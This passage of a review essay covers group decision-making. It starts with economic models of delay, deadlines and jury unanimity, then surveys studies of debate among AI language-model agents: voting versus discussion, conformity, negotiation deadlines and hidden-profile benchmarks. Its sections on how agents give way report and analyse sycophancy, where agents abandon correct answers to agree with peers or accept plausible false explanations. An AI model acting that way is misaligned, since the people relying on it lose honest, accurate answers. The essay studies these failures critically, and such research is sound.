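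The members of each group had identical interests and no private signals. The experiment therefore tests how voting rules affect haste, but not whether diversity improves accuracy or whether people share what they know.

### Delay that brings out the truth

A member with private information may have reason to exaggerate. In *Delay in Strategic Information Aggregation* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2010), the managers of a company's marketing and research divisions must choose between an advertising campaign and a new product. Each manager knows whether his own plan is definitely better, and if it is, both managers would want it. If neither plan is better, each prefers his own.

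Suppose the two managers vote once and toss a coin if they disagree. A manager who does not know that his plan is better thinks there is a 60% chance that the two plans are equally good and a 40% chance that the other plan is better. Insisting on his own plan instead of giving way gains him as much in the first case as it loses him in the second, and the first case is more likely, so he insists. Both managers therefore always insist, and the coin decides even when one of them knows the right answer. Damiano and colleagues prove that whenever the chance of real conflict is above one half, no procedure without delay or payments between the managers can do better for both of them than a coin toss.

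Repeated voting can break this impasse if each disagreement causes a delay that hurts both managers. A manager who knows his plan is better will keep insisting on it. One who does not know becomes more likely to give way after each round, because the other's persistence suggests that he knows his own plan is better. After a limited number of rounds, they have either agreed on the better plan or learned that neither plan is better. When the conflict between them is moderate, both managers expect to do better this way than with an immediate coin toss, even if each delay does very little harm.

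Damiano, Li and Suen (2011), in *Optimal deadlines for agreements*, asked how long a negotiation should last when two people favour different plans. Each knows only whether their own plan is good or poor, and at most one plan is good. Neither can prove what they know or pay the other to give way, and delay leaves both worse off. If they haven't agreed by the deadline, the plan is chosen by coin toss.

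Suppose two people each have a plan. A good plan is worth $1,000 more to each of them than a poor one, and each gains a further $400 if his own plan is adopted. If they had to decide at once, a person with a poor plan would insist on it only if he thought there was more than a 60% chance that the other plan was poor too. Below 60%, he gives way immediately and the best deadline is zero.

When the chance is somewhat higher, a positive, finite deadline can be best. With enough time, people with poor plans sometimes give way early. Those who remain become more confident that the other side has a good plan. They then hold out until the deadline, when they give way. The best deadline is the shortest one that produces this ending. With less time, people with poor plans would hold out to the end and leave the decision to the coin. More time would only add to the delay. If both plans are very likely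 to be poor, bringing out the information takes more time than it is worth, so the best deadline is zero again.

In this model, a last-minute settlement is efficient because each side has already learned from how long the other was willing to hold out, although an outsider might think the deadline had forced a premature consensus. This result depends on delay harming the people who hold out, and on the deadline leading to a coin toss. A unanimity rule is quite different, because it makes the last dissenter responsible for failure.

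In a later paper, *Optimal delay in committees* (2021), the same researchers considered committees that can impose only a limited delay after each disagreement. The best schedule imposes less than the maximum delay after some disagreements, and it makes members alternate between conceding as much as they can and not conceding at all.

### Free-riding early and silence late

Even people with the same interests can hold back information if finding it takes work. In *Delay and Deadlines*, Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2014) consider two partners who search separately for findings that would benefit both. Neither can see how hard the other is working. A partner can prove that he has a finding but not that he has none. Either can end the search, and both lose from delay until one does. The first finding is worth more than the second, and each partner would work for the first but not the second.

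Suppose the first finding is worth $1,000 to each partner and the second $600. Searching at full effort costs a partner $640 a week and produces one finding a week on average. Each week of delay costs each partner $30. These numbers satisfy the model's assumptions.

Without a deadline, each partner leaves most of the work to the other. In equilibrium they search at just under 5% of full effort and take nearly eleven weeks on average to produce one finding. Whoever makes the finding announces it, and both stop searching.

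Close to a deadline, both partners work as hard as they can, because each might otherwise reach the deadline with nothing. But a partner who succeeds keeps quiet, because the other would stop if she announced her finding. A second finding is worth $600 to him and would cost him $640. If he keeps working, he may produce a second finding, which would give her another $600 without any effort of her own. He suspects that she has already succeeded, but keeps working as long as there is at least a 10% chance that she has not.

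| Deadline | Average value of findings to each partner | What each partner keeps after effort and delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 weeks | $1,476 | $831 |
| 18 weeks | $1,476 | $360 |
| None | $1,000 | $360 |

The best deadline is 2.3 weeks, the longest for which both partners will work at full effort throughout. With 18 weeks they do no more work in total, but they spread it out and keep their findings secret until the end. Imposing an 18-week deadline where there was none would therefore raise the value of what they find and lengthen the average search from nearly 11 weeks to 18. *Time to Decide*, the 2011 version by Campbell and colleagues, describes the same surprising possibility for group decisions: a tighter deadline can increase both accuracy and the time a decision takes.

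A deadline can also be too tight. If the partners had only half a week, their findings would be worth about $725 on average, less than with no deadline. A tighter deadline raises the value of the findings only if the second finding is worth enough compared with the first.

Campbell and colleagues show that if the partners can choose the best deadline, they do better when each can keep a success private than when they must disclose it immediately, because the chance to benefit from the other's continued work makes success more valuable. This does not contradict the evidence from hidden profiles, because members of those groups already have the facts when they meet, while the partners in this model still have to find them. Everything the partners have found also counts when the project ends, even if they kept it secret. A short deadline for research followed by unhurried discussion would be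 consistent with both results.

The calculation assumes two partners who behave alike. With more partners, all of them will work at full effort for a shorter time, because each is less likely to make the first finding.

### Can a unanimity rule convict the innocent?

In the models with shared evidence, stricter voting rules make groups more careful. In 1998 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that requiring unanimity could make juries less careful when jurors hold private evidence and vote without talking.

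A vote matters only if it changes the result. Suppose twelve jurors each have a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand. The defendant goes free unless all twelve vote to convict. A juror whose signal suggests innocence can change the verdict only if the other eleven vote guilty. If those eleven were voting according to their own signals, the odds of guilt would be nearly 4,800 to 1 even after counting hers, so she should vote guilty. The other jurors can reason the same way, so some of them will vote against their own signals too, and a unanimous verdict becomes much weaker evidence than it appears.

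In equilibrium, jurors whose signals suggest innocence vote guilty just often enough that each is indifferent between the two votes. If jurors consider a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally bad, the results are:

| Votes needed to convict | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 21% | 48% |
| 7 of 12 | 4% | 12% |

The unanimity rule produces more errors of both kinds. If jurors instead need to be 80% certain to convict, under unanimity they convict only 2% of innocent defendants but acquit 79% of guilty ones. When seven votes are required, jurors can follow their own signals under either standard, so the second row stays the same.

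Several theorists have questioned how far this applies to real juries. Peter Coughlan (2000), cited by Damiano and colleagues, studied trials in which a hung jury leads to a new trial. He found conditions under which jurors do vote according to their signals. The prospect of a retrial matters because a lone vote for acquittal then does not free the defendant.

Another objection is that jurors talk. David Austen-Smith and Feddersen added a round of discussion to the model in 2006 and found that unanimity still led jurors to share less information, according to Lizzeri and Yariv. Dino Gerardi and Yariv allowed any form of communication and found that different voting rules made the same outcomes possible. However, their result covers only rules short of unanimity, so it does not fully answer an argument about unanimity.

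The experimental evidence favours Feddersen and Pesendorfer's critics. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups with common or conflicting interests. The voting rules produced clearly different results when participants could not talk, in line with the theory. Allowing discussion shrank these differences considerably, and groups did better under every rule. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument is therefore a serious warning about voting without discussion, but it probably exaggerates the danger for groups that discuss their evidence first.

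Records of real juries are harder to interpret. Lizzeri and Yariv cite a study of 326 cases in Birmingham, England, in 1975 and 1976, after a reform allowed criminal juries to convict or acquit by majority. Only 15 of the verdicts were not unanimous. Discussion may usually bring jurors to the same view, or jurors who had already lost the vote may have seen no point in recording their dissent.

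## Does debate among AI models correct errors or spread them?

Debate among AI models regularly turns wrong answers into right ones, and regularly does the opposite. Researchers can count both because AI agents leave a record of their initial answers, which jurors rarely do. Debating agents usually beat a single agent, but their advantage tends to shrink or disappear when they are compared with a vote among the same agents or with agents that each reconsider alone.

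### The standard procedure

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the procedure that most later experiments use in some form:

1. Several copies of a model separately answer the same question and give their reasoning.
2. A program shows each agent the others' responses and asks it for an updated answer, using those responses "as additional advice".
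3. The program repeats the second step for a fixed number of rounds.
4. In most versions, the commonest answer in the last round becomes the group's answer.

No agent has to defend a position, and all of them see the same question. Unlike the members of a hidden-profile group, they have no private information. They can still offer one another different attempts at the same problem, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next.

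Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds, with the ChatGPT of 2023:

| Method | Arithmetic | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One agent that reviews its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Vote among several agents | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Debate | 81.8% | 85.0% |

Debate also raised scores on tests of factual knowledge. In some cases all the agents started out wrong and still reached the right answer, which a vote on their initial answers could not have done.

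These early results are weaker than they look. The margins of error were around four points, so debate's lead over voting in grade-school maths could be chance. The factual tests didn't compare debate with voting at all. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) repeated the maths test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and also found that the winning method can depend on how a program reads the agents' answers. When they extracted answers as Du and colleagues had, debate scored 75% and voting 67%. When they told the agents to end with the answer in a fixed format, so that the program misread fewer of them, debate scored 89% and voting 94%.

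### How a correct agent gives way

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) describes a debate among agents running on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The question was how much more likely, as a percentage, it is to roll a number above 3 on a die than to roll two even numbers in a row.

At first the GPT-4o-mini agent reasoned correctly. Three of the six faces are above 3, so the chance of rolling above 3 is 50%. Half the faces are even, so the chance of rolling two even numbers is half of 50%, or 25%. The agent answered 25, the difference between the two percentages.

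The agent then reworked the problem after seeing the other agents' responses. It still put the chance of an even first roll at 50%, but now put the chance of an even second roll at two in six, as if the first roll had removed an even face from the die. That made the chance of two even numbers 16.7%, and the agent changed its answer to 33.3.

Wynn and colleagues present this as an example of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree too readily, which they suspect comes from training models to please human raters. But the example doesn't establish sycophancy, because they print the agent's two answers without the messages it read in between. The agent may have copied a peer's mistake or made a new one while redoing the sum. Hiding the peers' answers would prevent copied mistakes but not new ones.

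### What if agents only count answers?

Choi and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect little from debate. Suppose each of three agents has an urn with three red balls for the right answer and two blue balls for a wrong one. An agent answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, so at first it is right 60% of the time. After each round, every agent adds one ball to its urn for each of the three answers, including its own, matching the color drawn.

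| Right answers in the first round | Probability | Each agent's chance of being right next time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8, or 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8, or 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8, or 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8, or 37.5% |

The chances in the last column, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 60%. Choi and colleagues prove that if the agents are identical and all see one another's answers, each agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. A particular debate may move the agents towards the truth or away from it, but these movements cancel out over many debates, however many rounds there are.

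Voting helps in this example. The majority of the three first answers is right 64.8% of the time. If the agents vote after one round of discussion instead, accuracy falls slightly, to 64.2%, because all three urns then contain the same lucky or unlucky draws.

The result changes if right and wrong answers are not equally persuasive. Suppose agents can recognise a sound argument, so that each right answer adds two red balls while a wrong one still adds one blue ball. After one round, an agent's average chance of being right rises from 60% to 66%. If wrong answers add two balls and right answers add one, it falls to 53%.

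An individual agent's expected accuracy can also change if the agents differ in ability or see only some of the others. A strong agent among weak ones tends to get worse while the weak ones improve. The argument does not cover agents that hold different facts, because a peer's message may then contain new evidence.

The theorem assumes that agents count answers without judging the reasons behind them. Supporters of debate would reject that assumption, so the theorem does not prove that debate is useless. It is more useful as a baseline for what should happen if the reasons make no difference.

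Choi and colleagues say their agents' average accuracy stayed essentially flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. This was true on several tests, but over five rounds the Qwen2.5-7B agents' accuracy fell from 49% to 40% in formal logic and from 77% to 73% in grade-school maths. This suggests that on those two tests wrong answers were somewhat more persuasive than right ones.

They also tested what debate could achieve if, once an agent gave the right answer, the program kept it for the rest of the debate. After five rounds, these groups averaged 83% across seven tests, compared with 77% for a vote. A real system could not do this without already knowing the answers, but the experiment suggests that debate could improve a good deal if agents can learn to keep their right answers.

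### Debate against a vote

The main experiment in *Debate or Vote* compared groups of five agents on the same seven tests, which included maths, medicine and common sense:

| Model | One agent | Vote | Debate, two rounds | Debate, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Debate's lower average for Qwen after two rounds comes entirely from the arithmetic test, where the vote scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six tests, the two methods were level at about 73%. Llama's results are more consistent, with the vote ahead on five of the seven tests. In a smaller check with three GPT-4 agents, one round of debate scored within a point of the vote on all four tests.

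Wynn and colleagues compared the accuracy of the group's vote before and after discussion in ten groups of three AI agents, some with identical members and some mixed. On common-sense questions, accuracy fell in all ten groups. It fell in seven on MMLU, a set of exam questions covering many subjects, but rose in six on grade-school maths. Many of the changes were small enough to be chance, but some were not, such as the fall from 40% to 28% on MMLU in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents.

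Debate could help when weaker models outnumbered a stronger one. With one GPT-4o-mini agent and two Llama agents, discussion raised accuracy from 88.4% to 92.8% in maths and from 65% to 68% on MMLU. But GPT-4o-mini scored 93.2% and 82.6% on those tests by itself, so a user who knew which model was best would have done better to ask it alone. Debate among three copies of GPT-4o-mini changed accuracy by less than a percentage point on each test.

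Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, report gains from debate with larger models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam questions, one Qwen3-32B agent scored 66.5% and a debate among three scored 72.1%. Replacing one of the three with Llama-3.3-70B raised the score to 73.0%. But they compared debate with a single agent, not with a vote, so voting may have produced much of the gain. A debate between two Qwen3-32B agents scored only 66.6%, which fits that explanation, because two agents cannot outvote each other.

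*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) provides the best evidence that discussion can improve on a first vote. The researchers ran debates among three copies of the same model and counted collapses, in which a right majority became wrong, and corrections, in which a wrong majority became right. Many of both can occur with little change in overall accuracy. For the model GLM-4.6, accuracy on 200 questions fell only from 76.0% to 75.5%, but the debates produced six collapses and five corrections.

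In 6,525 debates among small open models on MMLU-Pro, Li, Liu and Yuen counted 251 collapses from a right answer to a wrong one and 804 corrections, so discussion raised accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points over the first vote. A developer who looked only at collapses might skip debate, and would then lose more than three corrections for every collapse prevented.

Debate did much better here than Choi and colleagues found with models of similar size. The number of agents may explain part of the difference. Three agents can easily give three different answers, and Li, Liu and Yuen's program then picked the first in alphabetical order. A vote among five is less likely to end in a tie, so the first vote among three is easier for debate to beat.

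### Debate against a second attempt

Debate also gives each agent another chance to answer, which might help even without discussion. To separate the two effects, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran groups of ten copies of a small model for three rounds under three conditions. In the first, the agents debated. In the second, each agent saw only its own previous answer and reconsidered it. In the third, each agent read solutions to unrelated problems, to check whether a longer prompt alone changed the results. All three conditions ended in a vote.

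| Test and model | One agent, one attempt | Debate | Unrelated solutions | Reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Hard maths, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Hard maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Hard exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Hard exam questions, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
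| Hard exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

In every comparison, agents that reconsidered alone did better than agents that debated, though the differences for Llama were not statistically significant. Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. In maths, solutions to unrelated problems helped Qwen more than other agents' solutions to the same problem.

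In maths, Ministral agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' work, compared with 15% on the exam questions. The extra text apparently disrupted their calculations. Conformity doesn't seem to be the main reason, because the group agreed less after debate than after private revision.

Bertalanič and Fortuna cut each model's reasoning to 140 tokens, roughly a hundred words, before passing it to its peers. On a hard maths problem, this cut could easily remove the step that would have changed another model's answer, so the experiment may underestimate how well debate works with full explanations.

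Li, Liu and Yuen ran a similar comparison with groups of three and got the opposite result. In 12 settings, private revision was between 1.4 and 4.8 percentage points less accurate than debate when every tie counted as a wrong answer. When they instead scored each tie by the chance that a random pick among the tied answers would be right, debate ranged from 1.6 points better to 0.4 points worse. Much of debate's advantage therefore came from settling ties. That advantage would matter less in groups of ten, where Bertalanič and Fortuna settled any ties by the agents' stated confidence.

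In a third comparison, debate was as accurate as having each agent reconsider alone. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions to five GPT-4o agents, with one round of revision whenever the agents disagreed. The first vote was right 76.2% of the time. Revision raised this to 77.35%, whether the agents reconsidered alone or read one another's full reasoning. Debate produced a correct majority on 107 questions where reconsidering alone did not, but failed to produce one on another 107 where reconsidering alone did. It also used 57% more tokens.

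### Why agents change their answers

Hao and colleagues ran their experiment mainly to find out how much of the change in agents' answers during a debate is due to their peers. On questions where the five agents disagreed, they gave each agent three separate chances to revise the same first answer: one without seeing its peers' answers, one seeing only their answers, and one seeing both their answers and their reasons.

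The researchers then classified each change of answer by the least information that was enough to produce it. If an agent changed its answer without seeing any peers' responses, they called the change instability. If it kept its answer when alone but adopted a peer's after seeing only the answers, they called the change conformity. If it adopted a peer's answer only after reading the reasons, the change is naturally described as persuasion.

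| Least information that produced a change | Changes | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, the agent reconsidered alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Peers' answers and reasons | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

These changes come from 5,200 cases, so 37% of the answers changed without any influence from peers. Counting every switch as conformity will therefore greatly exaggerate it. Of the agents that changed after seeing only their peers' answers, 55% had also changed when they reconsidered alone, though not always to the same answer.

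The last row is discouraging for debate, because explanations are supposed to help agents tell right answers from wrong ones. Among agents that changed their answer only after reading the explanations, slightly more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped.

The boundaries between the rows are approximate. Each agent reconsidered alone only once, and one that kept its answer might have changed it on another run, so the second row probably includes some instability. The wording of the request also affects how often answers change. In a separate test, 8.8% of answers changed when the researchers just repeated the question, and 16.7% changed when they told the agent to reconsider.

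The experiment also does not separate informational from normative influence, since the peers' answers are evidence even without their reasons. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* tries to measure sycophancy more directly by having GPT-5-mini read the debates and rate how sycophantic each agent was. On common-sense questions, agents with higher ratings abandoned right answers much more often, with a correlation of 0.90. But the researchers told GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their responses to match others without independent reasoning. The two measures overlap, so their high correlation is weak evidence that sycophancy caused the errors.

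A false explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Hao and colleagues showed an agent a wrong answer from one peer, either alone or with a plausible but false explanation. GPT-4o adopted the bare answer 64% of the time and the explained answer 87% of the time. The rate rose from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. The researchers picked questions on which agents seemed easy to mislead, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary debates, but the explanation raised the rate for all three models.

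GPT-4o was more likely to adopt a peer's wrong answer when the peer gave an explanation that didn't address the question than when it merely asserted that its answer was correct. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was less likely to do so. This suggests that GPT-4o, unlike DeepSeek-V4-Flash, responded partly to the mere appearance of reasoning.

### Are agents easier to mislead than to correct?

Several researchers have tested whether language models conform to scripted peers, much as Asch did with people. A benchmark by Weng, Chen and Wang, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, measures the effects of right and wrong guidance separately. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) reports that Weng, Chen and Wang found that conformity grows with the size of the majority.

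Qu and colleagues measured in one experiment how often peers' answers corrected a model's errors and how often they introduced new ones. Four models with seven to nine billion parameters answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, saw the answers of six simulated peers and then answered again. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Models that had started with the right answer abandoned it 15.6% of the time in the baseline and 62.9% of the time when all six peers agreed on the same wrong answer, an increase of 47 points. Models that had started with a wrong answer corrected it 32.7% of the time in the baseline and 51.5% of the time when all six peers were right, an increase of only 19 points.

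The comparison exaggerates the asymmetry. In the baseline, the right answer already led every wrong one by three votes to one. Making all the peers right extended a lead that already existed, while making them all wrong reversed it. It is fairer to compare the two unanimous conditions directly:

| Model | Right answers lost when all six peers were wrong | Wrong answers corrected when all six peers were right |
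|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |
| All four together | 62.9% | 51.5% |

The gap in this comparison is 11 points, and Qwen shows no such gap. Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and that the model's peers gave no reasons, which it might need to solve a problem it had failed. The evidence that small models follow a unanimous group is strong, but the evidence that errors spread more easily than corrections is much weaker.

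Hao and colleagues found the opposite tendency in GPT-4o. Among wrong agents with at least one peer that had the right answer, 33% adopted it after seeing only their peers' answers. Among agents that started out right, 24% adopted a wrong answer. The comparison adjusts for how many peers supported the agent's own answer.

But among the wrong agents that kept their answer when they reconsidered alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11% faced a majority that had it. In another test, which controlled how many of an agent's four peers were right, the agent's final accuracy was 6% with no correct peer, 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three. So even if agents are open to correction, a debate will tend to confirm whatever answer most of the group started with.

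Making agents less likely to change their answers has had mixed results. Du and colleagues reported that prompts encouraging agents to trust their own answers led to longer debates and better results. But when Qu and colleagues asked models to reflect once more before settling on an answer, the models lost fewer right answers to a wrong majority (41% instead of 64%) and also accepted fewer corrections from a right one (33% instead of 53%). Asking for step-by-step reasoning had a similar effect on both. Hao and colleagues prompted the agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer to be more independent, which reduced both good and bad changes and had no detectable effect on accuracy.

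### What carries over to newer models

Some of these findings rest almost entirely on older or smaller models. Choi and colleagues' case for voting comes mainly from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, with a brief check on GPT-4. Bertalanič and Fortuna's result favouring private revision comes from models with seven or eight billion parameters, as does most of the evidence that agents are easier to mislead than to correct.

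Other findings have held up in later models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus also change their answers without seeing a peer's answer, and sometimes adopt a peer's answer when they see one, but the rates vary widely. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

Li, Liu and Yuen included several newer models, which lost correct answers less often. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, but discussion overturned only 2.2% of Sonnet's correct majorities, compared with 8.5% of Llama's. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash each had one collapse in 200 debates. Strong models also have fewer errors to correct, so a low collapse rate does not make the debates worthwhile.

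The balance between corrections and collapses depends on the model and the task. On GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, debates among copies of DeepSeek V4 Flash produced 47 corrections and 10 collapses, a large net gain. Debates among copies of Mistral Small 4 produced 21 corrections and 20 collapses on the same questions, with almost no net gain.

Li, Liu and Yuen also tested models that reason at length before answering, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Both collapses and corrections occurred in all 11 combinations of model, task and setting. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, they could compare two levels of reasoning effort on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions:

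| Reasoning effort | Right majorities lost | Wrong majorities corrected | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.1% | 16.0% | 69.2% | 73.3% |
| Medium | 2.2% | 12.2% | 74.6% | 77.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by 4.1 points at low reasoning effort but only 2.4 at medium. Three agents that reasoned for longer and then voted without debating were slightly more accurate than three that reasoned briefly and debated for three rounds.

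## Do AI groups do better with more time?

AI groups often do better after exchanging answers once, but further rounds help less reliably and sometimes make results worse. Deadlines are a separate problem, because agents can run out of time even when they have enough turns to finish.

### Seconds, tokens, turns and rounds

A limit on an AI group's time can be set in seconds, tokens, turns or debate rounds. A limit in seconds covers everything that takes time, including slow reasoning before an agent writes. A token limit restricts how much the agents read and write, regardless of speed. A turn limit restricts the number of messages but not their length. A round limit restricts how many times each agent can respond to the others.

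Totals in these units can grow at very different rates. Suppose four agents each write 100 tokens per round and reread all earlier rounds before answering. Going from five rounds to twenty quadruples the number of rounds but increases the tokens they read nineteenfold, from 16,000 to 304,000, ignoring any savings from reusing earlier computation.

A model can count the turns in its transcript, but it cannot see a clock unless the software shows it one.

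### Running out of time with turns to spare

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of agents negotiated a job contract. One played the hiring manager and the other the candidate, and each had a private table showing how much every term was worth to it. The pairs had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The software deducted time for each message as if it were spoken at 150 words a minute, and the agents knew this.

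When GPT-5.1-chat-latest agents learned the time limit only at the start, they closed 12 of 300 deals, or 4%. When they also saw the seconds remaining at every turn, they closed 97 of 300, or 32%. With a limit of five to nine turns instead of a clock, they closed between 98% and 100%. The agents that learned the time limit only at the start exchanged 6.7 messages on average, and five were nearly always enough under a turn limit. They were evidently able to reach a deal but did not act as though time was running out.

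A plain reminder at every turn that the deadline was approaching, with no number in it, worked even better than the countdown. Repeating the original time limit was less effective, as a later test on three models showed:

| What the agents saw | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit stated once | 2.3% | 19.0% | 40.0% |
| Limit repeated every turn | 6.7% | 16.3% | 47.3% |
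| Seconds left shown every turn | 23.0% | 28.0% | 68.0% |

Telling agents to estimate the remaining time themselves raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest from 2% to 36% and GPT-4.1 from 43% to 56%, but GPT-5-mini went from 16% to 14%.

Reasoning can also use up the time an agent needs for talking. Qwen3-8B closed 31% of deals with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it produced about 2,500 tokens of reasoning per message and closed no deals, and showing it the countdown raised that rate to only 3%.

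The benefit of a countdown was statistically significant in only five of the ten model configurations. In a harder negotiation, no group of pairs closed more than 5% of its deals, with or without a countdown.

These negotiations also had no right answer, so closing a deal doesn't show that an agent decided correctly, and an agent may do better to walk away from a poor offer. The countdown did not appear to make the terms worse, since the final offers had almost the same total value in both conditions. But it raised the odds that an agent would accept a given offer more than sixfold. In a hidden profile, where the first proposal is usually wrong, the same readiness to accept could produce a premature consensus.

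### More rounds and more members in HiddenBench

The tasks in HiddenBench do have right answers. In one, four village leaders must evacuate to West City, East Town or North Hill. They all know that the city has hotels with supplies, that the town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to the hill. One leader also knows that the river is just below the bridge to the city, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to the town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the right answer is North Hill, which the leaders can still reach by the driveway.

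Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 200 tasks and kept the 57 that it usually solved with all the facts but rarely solved with only one agent's share. They added eight other tasks, five of them from research on human groups. Across 15 models, groups whose facts were split among the agents averaged about 50 percentage points below a single agent with all the facts. The best groups, made up of Gemini-2.5-Pro agents, scored 67.1%, which was 31 points below the same model with all the facts.

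The human comparison covers only three tasks and 24 groups of four, who chatted for fifteen minutes. In the human groups, discussion closed about 54% of the gap between first votes and fully informed choices, compared with only 31% for GPT-4.1 on the same tasks. With so few human groups, that difference is uncertain.

More rounds didn't solve the problem. On the same three tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy peaked at fifteen rounds and was lower at twenty. Even at its peak, accuracy was 50 points below what the model achieved when it had all the facts.

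Larger groups mostly did worse. Accuracy after discussion was 51.4% with three agents, 32.1% with four and 2.3% with seven. This drop could have happened without conformity, because the instructions for writing the tasks required every private fact to be necessary for the answer. If each agent mentions its own fact with probability 0.7, all the facts come up 34% of the time in a group of three but only 8% in a group of seven. Groups of different sizes also worked on different tasks, and groups of six did better than groups of five, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of size.

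### Using the same time differently

How the agents used their rounds mattered far more than how many they had. Li and colleagues tested a short procedure on 18 of the tasks, without telling the agents that they held different facts. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting.

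| Model | Ordinary discussion | Structured procedure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 17.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 4.3% | 74.3% |

The gains are very large for three short passes, but the test favours this procedure because the leading option in a hidden profile is wrong by design. Asking for reasons against it therefore nearly always points the group in the right direction. When the leading option is right, the same request could produce bad objections to it.

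In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had separate software control the discussion. After each message, it chose who should speak next and whether to ask for a challenge, a clarification or new evidence. It could also call on an agent that had said little. On HiddenBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro groups scored 43.1% when agents spoke in a fixed order and 100% when simple rules steered the discussion. A single DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent with all the facts scored 95.4%. Removing the option to call on quiet agents caused the largest average drop in accuracy, which fits the view that these groups fail mainly because agents don't share information that only they have.

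Steering also used more computation, because the software could try out every type of request and compare the likely results before accepting a message. The comparison between methods therefore doesn't show how they perform on the same token budget.

Babu and colleagues also tested letting groups vote to end their discussion early. They conclude that early voting helps small models by stopping repetitive or misleading talk, while large models benefit from talking longer, but their main HiddenBench results don't show this. When a language model steered the discussion, the option to vote early raised accuracy for four of the twelve models, lowered it for six and made no difference for two. Accuracy fell from 33.3% to 22.2% for the smallest model and rose from 95.6% to 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Average accuracy was about 80% with or without the option. On a separate set of travel-planning tasks,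 early voting raised average accuracy from 61.5% to 66.8%, so its value may depend on the task.

### Do stronger models outgrow the problem?

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives the best reason to think AI groups might do better with more time. In its hidden-profile test, groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investing and buying property. Each model went through 400 episodes. A majority of the group chose the better option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 agents, but in only 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

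The lower scores are poor even for a question with two options. A group of four succeeded if at least three agents voted for the right option, which would happen 31% of the time if each agent voted by coin toss. Mythos 5 did far better, but its groups still failed about 15% of the time on problems that one fully informed agent could almost always solve.

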